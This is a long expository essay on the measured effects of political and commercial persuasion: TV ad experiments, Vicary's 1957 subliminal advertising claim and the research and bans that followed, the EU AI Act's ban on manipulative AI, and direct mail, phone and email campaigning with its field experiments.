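In January 2006 Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let four political scientists randomise part of his re-election advertising. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw published the results in 2011, and J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* summarises them. The three-week campaign covered 20 media markets, areas served by the same local television stations. In 18 of them the researchers randomised the television ads' start dates and amount of airtime. Interviewers questioned a fresh sample of voters in each market every day, without mentioning the ads, and questioned them again five weeks later.

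The heaviest advertising improved Perry's standing relative to his rivals by about 6 percentage points. His standing averaged 4.73 points higher in weeks when the ads ran. The effect in the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero, and none remained by the March primary. Perry's radio ads had no significant effect at any point.

J-PAL calculates that shifting 5 percent of an electorate of 14 million means persuading 700,000 people. At $3 million for a week of the heaviest advertising, that is less than $5 each. A vote would cost far more, because only about 4.4 million Texans voted for governor that November, and a change of mind that lasts a week is useful only just before an election, when opponents are advertising too. Still, Washington Monthly reported that the advertising results, and those of other experiments that year on mail, automated calls and candidate appearances, greatly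 changed how Perry's strategist used time and money in 2010.

### Neighbouring counties, different ads

In *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) studied votes instead of survey answers by comparing neighbouring counties in different media markets. Campaigns buy airtime for a whole market at once. Most markets centre on a large city, and the counties along any one border hold only about 5 percent of the combined population of the markets involved, too few to influence how much a campaign buys. For example, Indiana and Cambria are neighbouring, largely rural counties in Pennsylvania that each gave Mitt Romney about 58 percent of the vote in 2012. Indiana is in the Pittsburgh market and Cambria is in the Johnstown-Altoona market.

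In the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, seeing 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other raised that candidate's winning margin by about half a percentage point. That equals a quarter of a point of vote share, since each vote that switches changes the margin by two votes. The ads had almost no effect on total turnout. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate a persuasion rate between 0.01 and 1.1 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for Fox News and about 28 percent for Father Coughlin. They point out that a few dozen half-minute ads provide much less exposure than a new channel available all year.

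Sides and colleagues extended the border comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, and checked it against a second analysis of all counties with available data. They showed how misleading a plain correlation can be. In presidential races, a 100-ad advantage was associated with an extra 0.158 points of vote share before they adjusted for each county's usual politics. In their strictest comparison, the same advantage added 0.018 points, about a ninth as much.

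| Office | Vote share gained per 100 extra ads (percentage points) | Change from a very large disadvantage in ads to a very large advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 0.5 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| House of Representatives | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

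An ad for a candidate for state treasurer has more than ten times the effect of an ad for a presidential candidate. Most voters already know a lot about presidential candidates and have firm views of them, but an ad may be most of what they learn about a candidate for treasurer. In surveys of hundreds of thousands of voters, advertising was more closely related to what people knew and thought about candidates in the lower races, which supports this explanation. The last column varies less because campaigns for minor offices buy far fewer ads.

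Sides and colleagues estimate that an extra vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. Even the last figure is at least 25 times the Texas one, which shows how much harder it is to win a vote in November than a favorable survey answer in a quiet month. These prices can still be worth paying. A $10 million advantage in one state would bring about 27,000 presidential votes, more than the winning margin in Michigan or Wisconsin in 2016.

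These election results also suggest that the Texas experiment may overstate how fast ads wear off. Ads shown in the summer had no effect on the outcome, but ads shown in September mattered about as much as those shown in October. This pattern fits effects that fade over several weeks better than effects that disappear within a week. The Texas estimate comes from one feel-good campaign in only 18 markets, about ten months before a general election.

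The two groups of researchers disagree about how ads change results. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared the turnout records of registered voters on either side of market borders and concluded that much of the effect comes from ads raising one party's turnout relative to the other's. Sides and colleagues found no consistent relationship between ads and the parties' relative turnout. They also found that ads for one office had little effect on the results for others. If ads worked mainly through turnout, they should affect other races, because someone whom a Senate ad brings to the polls will usually vote in those too. Persuasion is therefore the likelier explanation for the lower offices, although changes in turnout could still matter in presidential contests, where fewer people remain open to persuasion.

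### Do some ads work much better than others?

A small average effect could hide a few very effective ads among many useless ones, or ads that attract some viewers and repel others. To check for such variation, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 survey experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, they randomly assigned 34,000 people to watch one or two of 49 real campaign ads, or an ad for car insurance. Because they used the same method each week, differences in design could not explain differences between results.

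On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the largest favourable result in any week from more than 0.5 points on the rating scale to 0.43. Results differed little between attack and positive ads, Democrats and Republicans, or contested and safe states.

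That is strong evidence against any secret recipe for a hugely persuasive presidential ad, but weaker evidence that all ads are equally good. Each experiment had only one or two thousand participants, too few to tell reliably whether one ad was a percentage point better than another, and a difference that small can decide an election. Hewitt and colleagues' case for testing ads depends on differences of about that size. Coppock and colleagues also studied only presidential ads, mostly about two exceptionally famous candidates, so their average effect is probably too low for other races.

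### How rivals cancel each other out

When both sides advertise, the result depends on the gap between them:

change in vote share = effect per 100 ads × (own ads − opponent's ads) / 100

In Sides and colleagues' data on races for governor, the average county had 1,779 Democratic ads and 1,788 Republican ads in the last two months. At their border estimate of 0.055 points per 100 ads, each party's ads moved about 1 percentage point of the vote in its favor, for a net change of about 0.005 points. If only one party had advertised, the other would have lost about a point. Both can therefore be right to advertise, even though together they spend a great deal and barely change the result.

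These are averages, and many races are more lopsided. The formula also assumes that the thousandth ad works as well as the first, but Sides and colleagues found signs of diminishing returns only at very high volumes. Campaigns that advertise that much rarely gain much of an advantage, because their opponents usually match them.

Opposing ads can cancel each other out, which makes the effect of each easy to underestimate. A study that compares one candidate's spending with the result will find little effect if the opponent's spending rises at the same time. *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* points out this problem in the early research. The Texas experiment avoided it by assigning ads at random. If opposing ads cancel out, ads should matter more where one side can greatly outspend the other. Green (2011) makes this argument about a new democracy, where voters also had weaker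 party loyalties and less political knowledge than Americans. In the United States, Eisenhower's new use of television spots went largely unmatched for one election, until the Democrats hired their own agency.

### Candidates sold like soap

George Ball, an aide to Stevenson, complained that the Republicans were selling Eisenhower like "soap, ammoniated toothpaste, hair tonic, or bubble gum". That is alarming only if television advertising is very effective at selling such products. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) measured its effect on sales of 288 established brands of packaged consumer goods.

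Companies buy most television time months ahead and in bulk, and fill gaps with whatever is cheap and available. As a result, a brand's advertising often varies between places and weeks for reasons unrelated to local demand. Shapiro and colleagues used this variation to estimate how advertising affects store sales, after allowing for the usual differences between stores, seasons and months. Their estimates are *elasticities*, the percentage rise in present and future sales that follows a 1 percent rise in advertising. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

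At an elasticity of 0.014, doubling a brand's advertising raises its sales by about 1 percent. Suppose a brand sells $100 million a year, keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs, and spends $5 million on television. Spending another $5 million would add roughly $1 million in sales, of which the brand would keep $300,000, so it would lose most of the money. In the actual data, at the same margin, the median brand lost 88 cents of every dollar it spent on a typical week's ads. Only a third of brands were better off with their advertising than with none.

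Shapiro and colleagues suggest several reasons why companies keep buying. Managers may damage their careers by showing that their own campaigns lose money, and many overestimate what advertising does to begin with. Reviews of published studies gave average elasticities above 0.15, more than six times the new mean. Randomised experiments on cable viewers in the 1980s gave 0.05 for established products. Television advertising may have become less effective since then, but the gap between 0.15 and 0.05 is probably due more to weak methods and journals' preference for striking results. The new figures do not cover launches of unfamiliar products, where ads may work better, as they do for unfamiliar candidates.

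Ball and Stevenson were right that campaigns would use the techniques of consumer advertising. In the 2015–16 election cycle, American campaigns and their allies aired more than 4.25 million television ads at a cost of over $2.75 billion. Ball also predicted that professional actors would eventually run for president, and Ronald Reagan won in 1980, though he had by then served eight years as governor of California. Stevenson was wrong to expect the public to recoil from these techniques. Their complaint also misled people into thinking that advertising could sell a president to voters who would not otherwise want him. A typical television ad barely raises sales of a consumer product, and even a hundred extra campaign ads move the presidential vote by only 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points.

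### Disclosure in the United States, a ban in Britain

American television began under radio's rules, which required stations to give candidates equal opportunities and to announce who had paid for a broadcast. The first major federal law aimed at campaign advertising on television, the Federal Election Campaign Act, took effect in 1972, after President Richard Nixon vetoed an earlier bill. It capped what candidates for federal office could spend on media, with a lower cap for broadcasting, and required them to report their finances. Congress replaced the media cap with limits on total spending in 1974. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down those limits as a restriction on free speech, except for presidential candidates who accept public money.

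The disclosure requirement survived, and Congress strengthened it in 2002 with the "stand by your ad" rule. A candidate for federal office must appear or be pictured in the campaign's television ads and say that he or she approves the message. Outside groups must state who is responsible for theirs. The rule applies to television ads however they are made, including those made with AI. Counting from 1952, Congress took twenty years to cap spending, and the cap lasted only two years. It took fifty years to require spoken approval.

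The Television Act 1954, which created commercial television in Britain, prohibited any advertisement "directed towards any religious or political end", so the ban was in place before the first commercial channel opened the following year. The current ban, in the *Communications Act 2003*, extends beyond elections to ads meant to change the law in any country or to influence public opinion on a controversial subject in Britain. Parties get free airtime instead, because the Act requires the main public service channels and national radio stations to carry their broadcasts.

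An animal rights group challenged the ban after failing to get a 20-second ad on the air in 2005. The ad showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Animal Defenders International v. The United Kingdom* (2013) sets out the arguments. The government and the British courts held that without a ban, rich interests could buy more of the public debate than everyone else. The media lawyer Eric Barendt had called it a "monstrous and unjustifiable infringement of freedom of expression" to stop a charity with a political programme from paying for a short commercial. He also saw no sense in allowing ads for cars but not ads against them. The European court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. Katie Ghose, then head of the Electoral Reform Society, welcomed the decision. She noted in *A vote that could have changed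 Britain* (2013) that one Senate race in Pennsylvania had cost $40 million, compared with $31 million for Britain's three main parties in an entire general election.

One High Court judge in the case thought it beyond serious debate that broadcasting was more potent than any other medium. The American studies suggest that a single ad has little or no effect. The financial argument for a ban is stronger. If large parties' ads mostly cancel each other out, a ban spares those parties an expensive contest that neither side can safely leave, and they lose little. Small campaigns and unknown candidates lose more, because ads help most when voters know little about a candidate or cause.

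An official committee that endorsed the ban in 1998 warned that cable television and the internet might offer ways around it. The ban still applies only to television and radio, and British parties can buy as much online advertising as their overall spending limits allow.

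## Subliminal advertising and the 1957 scare

In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced a way to advertise using *subliminal* messages, which are words, pictures or sounds too brief or faint for people to be aware of them. Many commentators expected the technique to give advertisers and politicians control over what the public wanted. It never raised sales in any test that outsiders could check, and his company soon closed.

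### Popcorn and Coca-Cola

Vicary made his announcement at a press conference in New York on 12 September. For six weeks, he said, a special projector in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen during the film. Each message lasted 1/3000 of a second, and one appeared every five seconds. *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013) reports his claim that, among 45,699 cinema-goers, sales of popcorn had risen by 57.5 percent and sales of Coca-Cola by 18.1 percent.

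Vicary's figures are precise, but he never published the study, although psychologists and advertising professionals repeatedly asked him to, according to Vokey's *Subliminal Messages* (2013). Even if the figures were genuine, they would have proved little. The Wall Street Journal report, which Radford quotes at length in *Under the Threshold* (2007), compared sales during the six weeks with the cinema's usual sales, so hot weather or a popular film could also have caused the increase.

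In 1962 Vicary told an interviewer that his company had done only the research it needed to file a patent, and that the amount of data he had was "too small to be meaningful". Vokey takes this as an admission that Vicary made up the whole study. His statement is consistent with a tiny trial, but not with the one he had described.

### Why so many people believed him

A few months before Vicary's announcement, Vance Packard had published *The Hidden Persuaders*, which became an enormous bestseller, as Mark Crispin Miller recalled in WNYC Studios' *Spur of the Moment*. The book was mainly about motivation research, in which psychologists interviewed consumers to find motives they did not know they had. Ernest Dichter, its best-known practitioner, told the advertising agency for Ivory soap that bathing was an erotic experience and told Chrysler that men saw a car as a kind of wife or mistress.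 Packard also popularised the phrase "subthreshold effects", according to Rogers and Smith in *Public Perceptions of Subliminal Advertising*. Vicary's timing was good because Packard's readers already suspected advertisers of working on the unconscious mind, and Vicary seemed to have built a machine that did so.

*The Nation* called subliminal advertising the most alarming discovery since the Gatling gun. In the *Saturday Review*, Norman Cousins asked why a device that could sell popcorn could not also sell politicians or destroy a reputation. Senator Charles Potter warned that teetotallers might find themselves wanting a beer. In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Aldous Huxley predicted that a future dictator would install subliminal projectors in schools and hospitals.

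In November, Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported that about 20 members of Congress had written to the FCC. The FCC's chairman, John Doerfer, replied that the commission was investigating but could not censor programmes, and he doubted that it had full jurisdiction. Some FCC engineers also doubted that the method would work on television, because even half a television frame lasted far longer than 1/3000 of a second and viewers would probably notice it.

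A few people in advertising made better forecasts. Walter Weir, an advertising executive who had recently debated Packard, wrote that December in *Subliminal Projection* that a weak message would cost an advertiser as much as a strong one. He expected the technique to disappear like earlier advertising fads. Vicary himself told reporters that his messages could reach only viewers who were "psychologically receptive", a much more modest claim than his sales figures implied.

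### Trials on the air

Broadcasters soon tried the idea themselves. WTWO, a television station in Bangor, Maine, inserted "Write W-TWO" into some of its filmed programmes about once every 11 seconds to see whether it would receive more letters. It used the message on alternate days, which gave it a comparison that Vicary's account lacked. After two months, the station's president could not tell whether the message had any effect, according to Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking*.

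In January 1958 Vicary demonstrated his machine to the FCC and members of Congress in Washington. He flashed "eat popcorn" and "fight polio" for a twentieth of a second each, 150 times as long as the flashes he said he had used in the cinema test. Motion Picture Daily's *FCC Shown Subliminal* (1958) reported that no observer saw the messages, but the demonstration did not test whether they changed anyone's behaviour.

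The next month, about 300 broadcasters and advertising men in San Francisco watched a film with a hidden advertisement for Coca-Cola. When the organisers asked which product it had promoted, the most common guesses were Chrysler and Wrigley's gum, and nobody named Coca-Cola, according to Television Digest (1958). Thirty-two said they felt thirsty, but there was no comparison group to show whether the advertisement was the cause.

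In the most informative public trial, also in 1958, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call now" 352 times during a popular Sunday programme. Nobody called, and Vokey reports no increase in telephone use. When the broadcaster invited viewers to guess the message, about 500 wrote in. None guessed correctly, but almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty. They had presumably read about the popcorn, so the publicity seems to have influenced them more than the hidden message did. An independent research company also tested Vicary's machine under controlled conditions and found no increase in sales of popcorn or cola.

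### Three claims that people ran together

The public argument mixed up three claims: that the mind can process something without awareness, that an unnoticed message can nudge a person toward a choice they are already inclined to make, and that such a message can create a desire the person didn't already have. The third claim caused the alarm, and Senator Potter's teetotallers illustrate it.

Psychologists have supported the first claim since the nineteenth century. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves on tiny differences in pressure on their fingertips and did better than chance even when they were sure they were guessing. Vokey uses such results to distinguish two thresholds. Below the *subjective* threshold, people believe they have perceived nothing but may still guess better than chance. Below the *objective* threshold, they guess no better than chance, and Vokey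 finds no compelling evidence that a message that weak has any effect. He places Vicary's flashes of 1/3000 of a second well below the objective threshold, so the cinema test could not have worked as described.

More recent experiments suggest that people can process some quite complex material without consciously seeing it. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* found that an unseen logo of a familiar brand, such as McDonald's, affected how people categorised the brand's name more than five seconds later. But it is hard to prove that participants saw nothing. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* that a small or unreliable test of awareness can miss people who did glimpse the words.

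The evidence that subliminal advertising nudges people's choices is weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined 23 results from nine articles in which people chose between products or rated how likely they were to buy them. The average correlation between receiving a hidden message and choosing the product was 0.0585, which Trappey considers a very small effect.

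A correlation of 0.0585 is a larger effect than it looks. If half of all participants chose the advertised product, it would mean that about 53 percent chose it after a hidden message and 47 percent chose it without one. Six points would be a large effect for an ordinary political ad. The weakness of the individual results behind the average is a stronger reason for doubt. Trappey marks only three of the 23 as statistically significant support. In one study of 425 people, the result was significant for one of four products, while two others did worse with the hidden material than without it. The choices were also trivial, such as between brands of cheese or perfume, and were usually made in a laboratory.

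Ten years later, researchers revived the idea in a more limited form. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006), Karremans, Stroebe and Claus flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, in two experiments. Participants became more likely to choose it over another drink, but only if they were thirsty. Bermeitinger and colleagues found the same pattern with a product meant to improve concentration. Only tired participants consumed more of the brand whose logo they had unknowingly seen. Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues then asked 173 students to choose hypothetically between 7-Up and Nestea after a 17-millisecond flash of one of the names. The Psychologist reported that warning the students about the hidden message beforehand protected them from it.

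Lynn Huestegge tried to reproduce the thirst effect in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*. A first experiment with 230 people found some signs of it. A second, with 146 people whom the experimenters had made as thirsty as they could, found no effect. Related research also gives little reason to trust the earlier studies. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods in advance, have largely failed to reproduce the best-known claims that subtle cues change behaviour. There may still be a small effect on people who already want a drink, but nobody has shown it reliably.

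Even a reliable effect of this kind would only change which drink thirsty people choose. No experiment has shown that a hidden message can create a desire. Norman Dixon, a leading researcher on unconscious perception, reviewed the literature and did not find a "shred of valid published evidence" for subliminal brainwashing. An advertiser would also need to know whether a hidden message works better than the same message in plain view, and Messaris notes that research on subliminal advertising had not answered that question.

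According to surveys that Vokey cites, 41 percent of Americans knew of subliminal advertising within months of the 1957 press conference. By the 1980s more than 80 percent did, and about 70 percent of those believed it increased sales. Vendors sold them about $50 million worth of subliminal self-help tapes a year, for weight loss, self-esteem and better bowling scores.

### Bans by broadcasters and by law

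By January 1958, four months after Vicary's announcement, all three national US television networks had banned the technique. The National Association of Broadcasters also prohibited its members from using it. Both restrictions were voluntary. That February, Representative Jim Wright introduced a bill that would have let courts fine offenders up to $5,000 or jail them for 30 days, but Congress did not pass it.

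The FCC took a clear position only in January 1974, after a television commercial for a children's game flashed the words "Get it". It declared that subliminal broadcasts were contrary to the public interest whether or not they worked, because the broadcaster intended to deceive. This was a policy statement for licensed stations, not a detailed rule. Britain had a legal ban by 1964, in that year's Television Act, and the Communications Act 2003 still requires broadcasters to avoid techniques that influence people without their being fully aware of it.

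The regulatory lag was at most seven years in Britain and, if the FCC's statement counts as a binding rule, about sixteen in the United States. The industry restricted itself much faster, probably because doing so lost it so little revenue. Television stations earned their money from visible advertising, and no important client depended on subliminal advertising. Weir thought the first advertiser to use it on television would draw a huge audience and a "whirlwind of controversy", and he would have hated to be the second. The response was fast because the public was alarmed and nobody had much to lose, so its speed does not show how well the technique worked.

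The bans complicate the record because they kept the method off the air, which limited large tests in everyday conditions and may have prevented some use. But the early trials had already given advertisers little reason to want it. In the best-known political case, a Republican television ad in 2000 briefly showed the word "rats", a fragment of "bureaucrats". *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, a later study of subliminal advertising, reports that the backlash forced the ad off the air.

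### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The European Union gave the old fear a new legal form in its AI Act of 2024. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a practice only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
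- The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's original proposal, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. The much wider final text also covers systems that manipulate people without being intended to, and it includes financial harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, the maximum fine for a company has been €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

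The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban do not bind the courts. Their examples of subliminal techniques include images or text flashed too briefly for people to notice consciously, much like the messages in Vicary's story. The guidelines treat lawful persuasion as outside the ban, and the Act's preamble makes a similar allowance for common and legitimate advertising.

An AI-run version of Vicary's cinema test would probably not breach Article 5(1)(a), even if it worked, because buying popcorn is not significant harm. On television or a streaming service it would still be illegal, since the EU's audiovisual rules ban subliminal techniques in advertising without requiring proof of harm. For conversational AI, the words "manipulative or deceptive" matter more than "subliminal", because users can read everything a chatbot writes. The difficult part would be showing that the system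 led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Nobody can observe what a particular user would have done without the chatbot, so the best evidence would come from comparing groups who used it with similar groups who did not.

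## Mailing lists, telephone calls and fundraising email

Subliminal advertising alarmed the public and did nothing useful for advertisers. Campaigns got far more out of writing to, telephoning and later emailing named people on a list. Unlike a broadcaster, a campaign with a list can approach only the people most likely to respond, record what each of them does, and ask again. Consultants have sold this service for sixty years, and it has done much more to raise money and turnout than to change minds.

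### Richard Viguerie's donor list

After the Republican Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election, a fundraiser named Richard Viguerie spent several weeks in the office of the clerk of the House of Representatives. The office kept files on everyone who had given Goldwater $50 or more. The public could read the files but not photocopy them, so Viguerie and several women he had hired copied 12,500 names and addresses by hand.

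Moriyama (2022), in *Empire of Direct Mail*, describes the company that grew from this list. By 1978 it had 300 employees, two large IBM computers and 3,000 reels of magnetic tape, which held the names of about 15 million people likely to give to conservative causes. It grossed more than $15 million a year. The computers constantly added and deleted names and picked out the people most likely to answer the next appeal, and the printers personalised each letter. Hundreds of thousands of people sent back cheques for $10, $15 or $25.

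What people had already done was the most useful thing on the tapes. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, still found this half a century later: campaigns learn more from citizens' own behaviour and replies than from the consumer data that gets so much attention. (Nickerson had been director of experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, whose voter database was a forerunner of online targeting.)

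In 2005, Viguerie's companies told the FEC, the federal regulator of campaign finance, that he had pioneered the field and that political committees had copied him. Moriyama shows that many others worked in it too. Harold Oram was raising money by mail for liberal groups in the 1950s. The Republican National Committee began its own mail programme in 1962, which brought in $500,000 in its first year and supplied 82 percent of the committee's funds by 1967. In Moriyama's view, Viguerie stood out because he understood that angry and partisan letters raised the most. Liberal groups wrote more positive letters and raised less.

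The parties adopted computers about as quickly as they had adopted television. By January 1966, Michigan's Republicans were using computers to process their fundraising. This was about fifteen years after the first commercial computers and six years after IBM announced the 1401, a model that many ordinary firms could afford. By the late 1970s, computerised mail was a standard service.

The letters were expensive to send. The 60 Plus Association, a client of Viguerie's, gave its first-year accounts in The Washington Times (2003) while defending him. His letters raised $1.3 million, but the association could spend only $100,000 of it on its programmes, or less than 8 cents of each dollar. Postage cost $586,000; envelopes, paper and computer work cost $500,000; and Viguerie's firm received $74,613, a fee that looks modest. First-year figures tend to be the worst, because most of the letters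 go to strangers, and people who have given once are cheaper to ask again. But Viguerie's business gained names as well as fees. According to the brief to the FEC, a sister company kept a master file of names acquired through the agency's work, so a mailing that left the client little could still add to the list that Viguerie's companies used for other clients.

Moriyama also credits direct mail with helping to move the Republican Party to the right, by financing conservative groups and connecting people who never attended a meeting. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is letters and organisational records, and nobody can know how the party would have developed without direct mail. Any advantage in technique was temporary, as with television. By 2004, Viguerie complained in NonProfit PRO's *Political Direct Marketing 2004* (2004) that the Democrats had basically erased the Republicans'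 long lead in raising money by post.

### Phone banks and the first large field experiments

In a phone bank, volunteers or paid callers work through a list of numbers. A robocall replaces the caller with a recording and a machine that dials. Campaigns began using telephones in bulk decades after the telephone was invented, and the timing depended more on the cost of calls than on the date of the invention. Flat-rate long-distance service, which AT&T introduced in 1961, made large phone banks affordable, and automatic diallers made recorded calls almost free in the 1980s.

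Mail and phone firms had no good evidence that their products raised turnout until the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran an experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven in 1998. In-person visits raised turnout far more than mail did, and calls from a commercial phone bank had no detectable effect.

Later experiments confirmed that most of what consultants were selling did little, but they also showed that the wording could matter more than the medium. In 2006 Gerber, Green and Christopher Larimer sent Michigan households letters that listed whether they and their neighbours had voted in recent elections, and promised an updated list after the next one. Turnout rose from about 30 percent to 38 percent. Few candidates would sign a letter like that, but milder versions spread through the industry. In Good Authority, a political science website, Joshua Kalla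 and David Broockman reported that messages using such psychological techniques raised turnout by an average of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for ordinary turnout messages.

### Email and the message test

Email removed the two largest costs in the 60 Plus accounts. The Republican John McCain raised more than $1 million online within days of winning the New Hampshire primary in 2000, about five years after the public began to use email in large numbers. Howard Dean, a little-known former governor of Vermont, then built his campaign for the 2004 Democratic nomination around online supporters. He raised $14.8 million in the third quarter of 2003, then a record for a Democrat. He came third in Iowa, the first contest, and soon dropped out, so he had used his list much more successfully to find donors than to win over other voters.

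Obama raised $690 million online for the 2012 election, most of it through email, according to WVTF's *Hey Insert Name Here Check Out These Campaign Fundraising Emails* (2016). Online fundraising kept growing. Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican digital firm, wrote in Campaigns & Elections' *The Campaign Industry’s Tipping Point* that digital sources supplied 11 percent of political money in 2014, and that campaigns raised over $7 billion online by 2020. Candidates now routinely pay $2 to $5 for each name on a list.

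Obama's staff chose their emails by randomised testing, often called A/B testing. A test with invented numbers works like this:

1. Writers produce 18 versions of an email, with different subject lines, messages, layouts or suggested donations.
2. A computer randomly picks 180,000 addresses from a list of 10 million and divides them at random into 18 groups of 10,000.
3. The campaign sends each group a different version at the same time, so that the day's news and the hour affect all the groups equally.
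4. A few hours later, analysts divide the money from each version by the number of addresses. Suppose the best version brought in 40 gifts of $50, or 20 cents per address, and a weak one brought in 9 gifts of $50, or 4.5 cents.
5. The campaign sends the best version to the other 9.82 million addresses. At the same rates it will raise about $1.96 million, while the weak one would have raised about $440,000.

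Small differences in any randomised experiment may be due to luck. Chance would typically move a result of 40 gifts up or down by about six, so this test can distinguish 40 gifts from 9 but not from 36.

In a June 2012 test, analysts for Obama's campaign projected that an email with the subject line "I will be outspent" would raise $2.5 million, compared with $545,000 for "Thankful every day". Michelangelo D'Agostino, one of the analysts, told the Harvard Gazette that "uglier things tended to work better". According to Bloomberg Businessweek, as quoted by Power Line, the winning email beat 17 other versions and raised more than $2.6 million. The email, preserved in ProPublica's *I will be outspent* (2012), warned that Obama was on course to be the first modern president to be outspent while seeking re-election. It stressed that Mitt Romney's own campaign, and not just outside groups, would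 outspend him. Obama's campaign ended up spending far more than Romney's. The test had measured how much money the warning raised and took no account of whether it was accurate.

Other campaigns quickly copied the method and the chatty style. A consultant told Good Morning America in 2014 that clients looked at Obama and said, "I want what he's having". Michigan Public (2015) reported that most political operations were carefully testing their appeals by the end of 2015. Email took about five years to reach a major campaign, and testing it became routine about fifteen years later.

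Some observers expected testing to win votes as it had raised donations. In May 2012 the journalist Sasha Issenberg (2012) described how Obama's campaign was using experiments to find out which ads worked, under a headline suggesting that this "could swing the 2012 race". Pacific Standard's *Obama's Not-So-Big Data* later replied that data had not won the election, as Obama's own analysts acknowledged, but that campaigns would increasingly work this way. That prediction of wider use has held up much better than the prediction that testing could swing elections.

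It is also much easier to test whether a message raises money than whether it changes votes. Donations arrive within hours, and the campaign knows which email prompted each one. Votes are secret, and people cast them weeks or months after hearing from a campaign, so a consultant has to run a survey, which costs more and gives a less certain answer. This may be part of the reason the industry got better at raising money first.

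### The 49 experiments on changing votes

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments and similar studies with nine new ones. They found that, on average, campaign contact in the last two months of a general election had about zero effect on vote choice. From the existing studies alone, their best guess was that campaign contact persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading was one in 175.

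The new studies tested doorstep conversations, which should persuade better than a letter or a recording. Working America, a group affiliated with trade unions, first recruited voters by post for a long online survey on many subjects. In the experiments, its canvassers then visited them and either argued for a candidate or talked about something unrelated. Later surveys, which did not mention the visit, asked both groups how they would vote. The comparison included only people who had opened the door, which kept the two groups alike. Two of the nine studies instead followed the opinions of contacted and uncontacted voters over several weeks, without random assignment.

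Combining these results with earlier ones, Kalla and Broockman estimated that a visit or telephone call late in a campaign raised support by 0.58 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). For mail, advertisements and leaflets, the estimate was 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83). Working America's canvassers were able to persuade voters in at least one election, Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where they raised support for a candidate by about 11 points.

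Primaries and ballot measures are exceptions to the rule. Contact worked in both because voters cannot rely on party labels, so a campaign's information counts for more. Early contact is another exception, but a less useful one for campaigns. Contact months before a general election often changed people's answers for a while, but the change had faded by election day, and the same methods no longer worked close to the vote. The table gives effects in percentage points, and only those in the second column are statistically significant.

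| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured near or after the election | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state special election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Campaigns have occasionally persuaded people late in a general election by choosing carefully whom to contact. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group wrote only to voters who had said in a survey that they supported abortion rights. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator opposed abortion rights. The letters raised support for his opponent by 3.9 percentage points. Few campaigns could repeat this, because most voters do not answer surveys.

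Working America used experiments to decide which voters to contact. In North Carolina, a leaflet attacking the Republican governor seemed to win over black voters and put off white voters, so the group took many white voters off its list. In a brief on the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that targeting based on early experiments had gained 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state. That is a large gain, but the follow-up studies of the retargeted visits lacked random assignment. With so many null results elsewhere, a few positive ones could also be flukes.

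The main objection to "zero" is that the experiments are too small to distinguish it from an effect that would matter. At the middle estimate of 0.58 points, a campaign that talked to a quarter of all voters would gain about 0.15 points of the total vote and widen its margin by 0.3 points. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 0.2 points. Few campaigns have conversations with that many people, and the true effect may well be zero, but the data cannot rule out an effect large enough to decide a race that close. Kalla and Broockman themselves note that most of the experiments measured one additional contact, and that many tiny effects could add up over a whole campaign.

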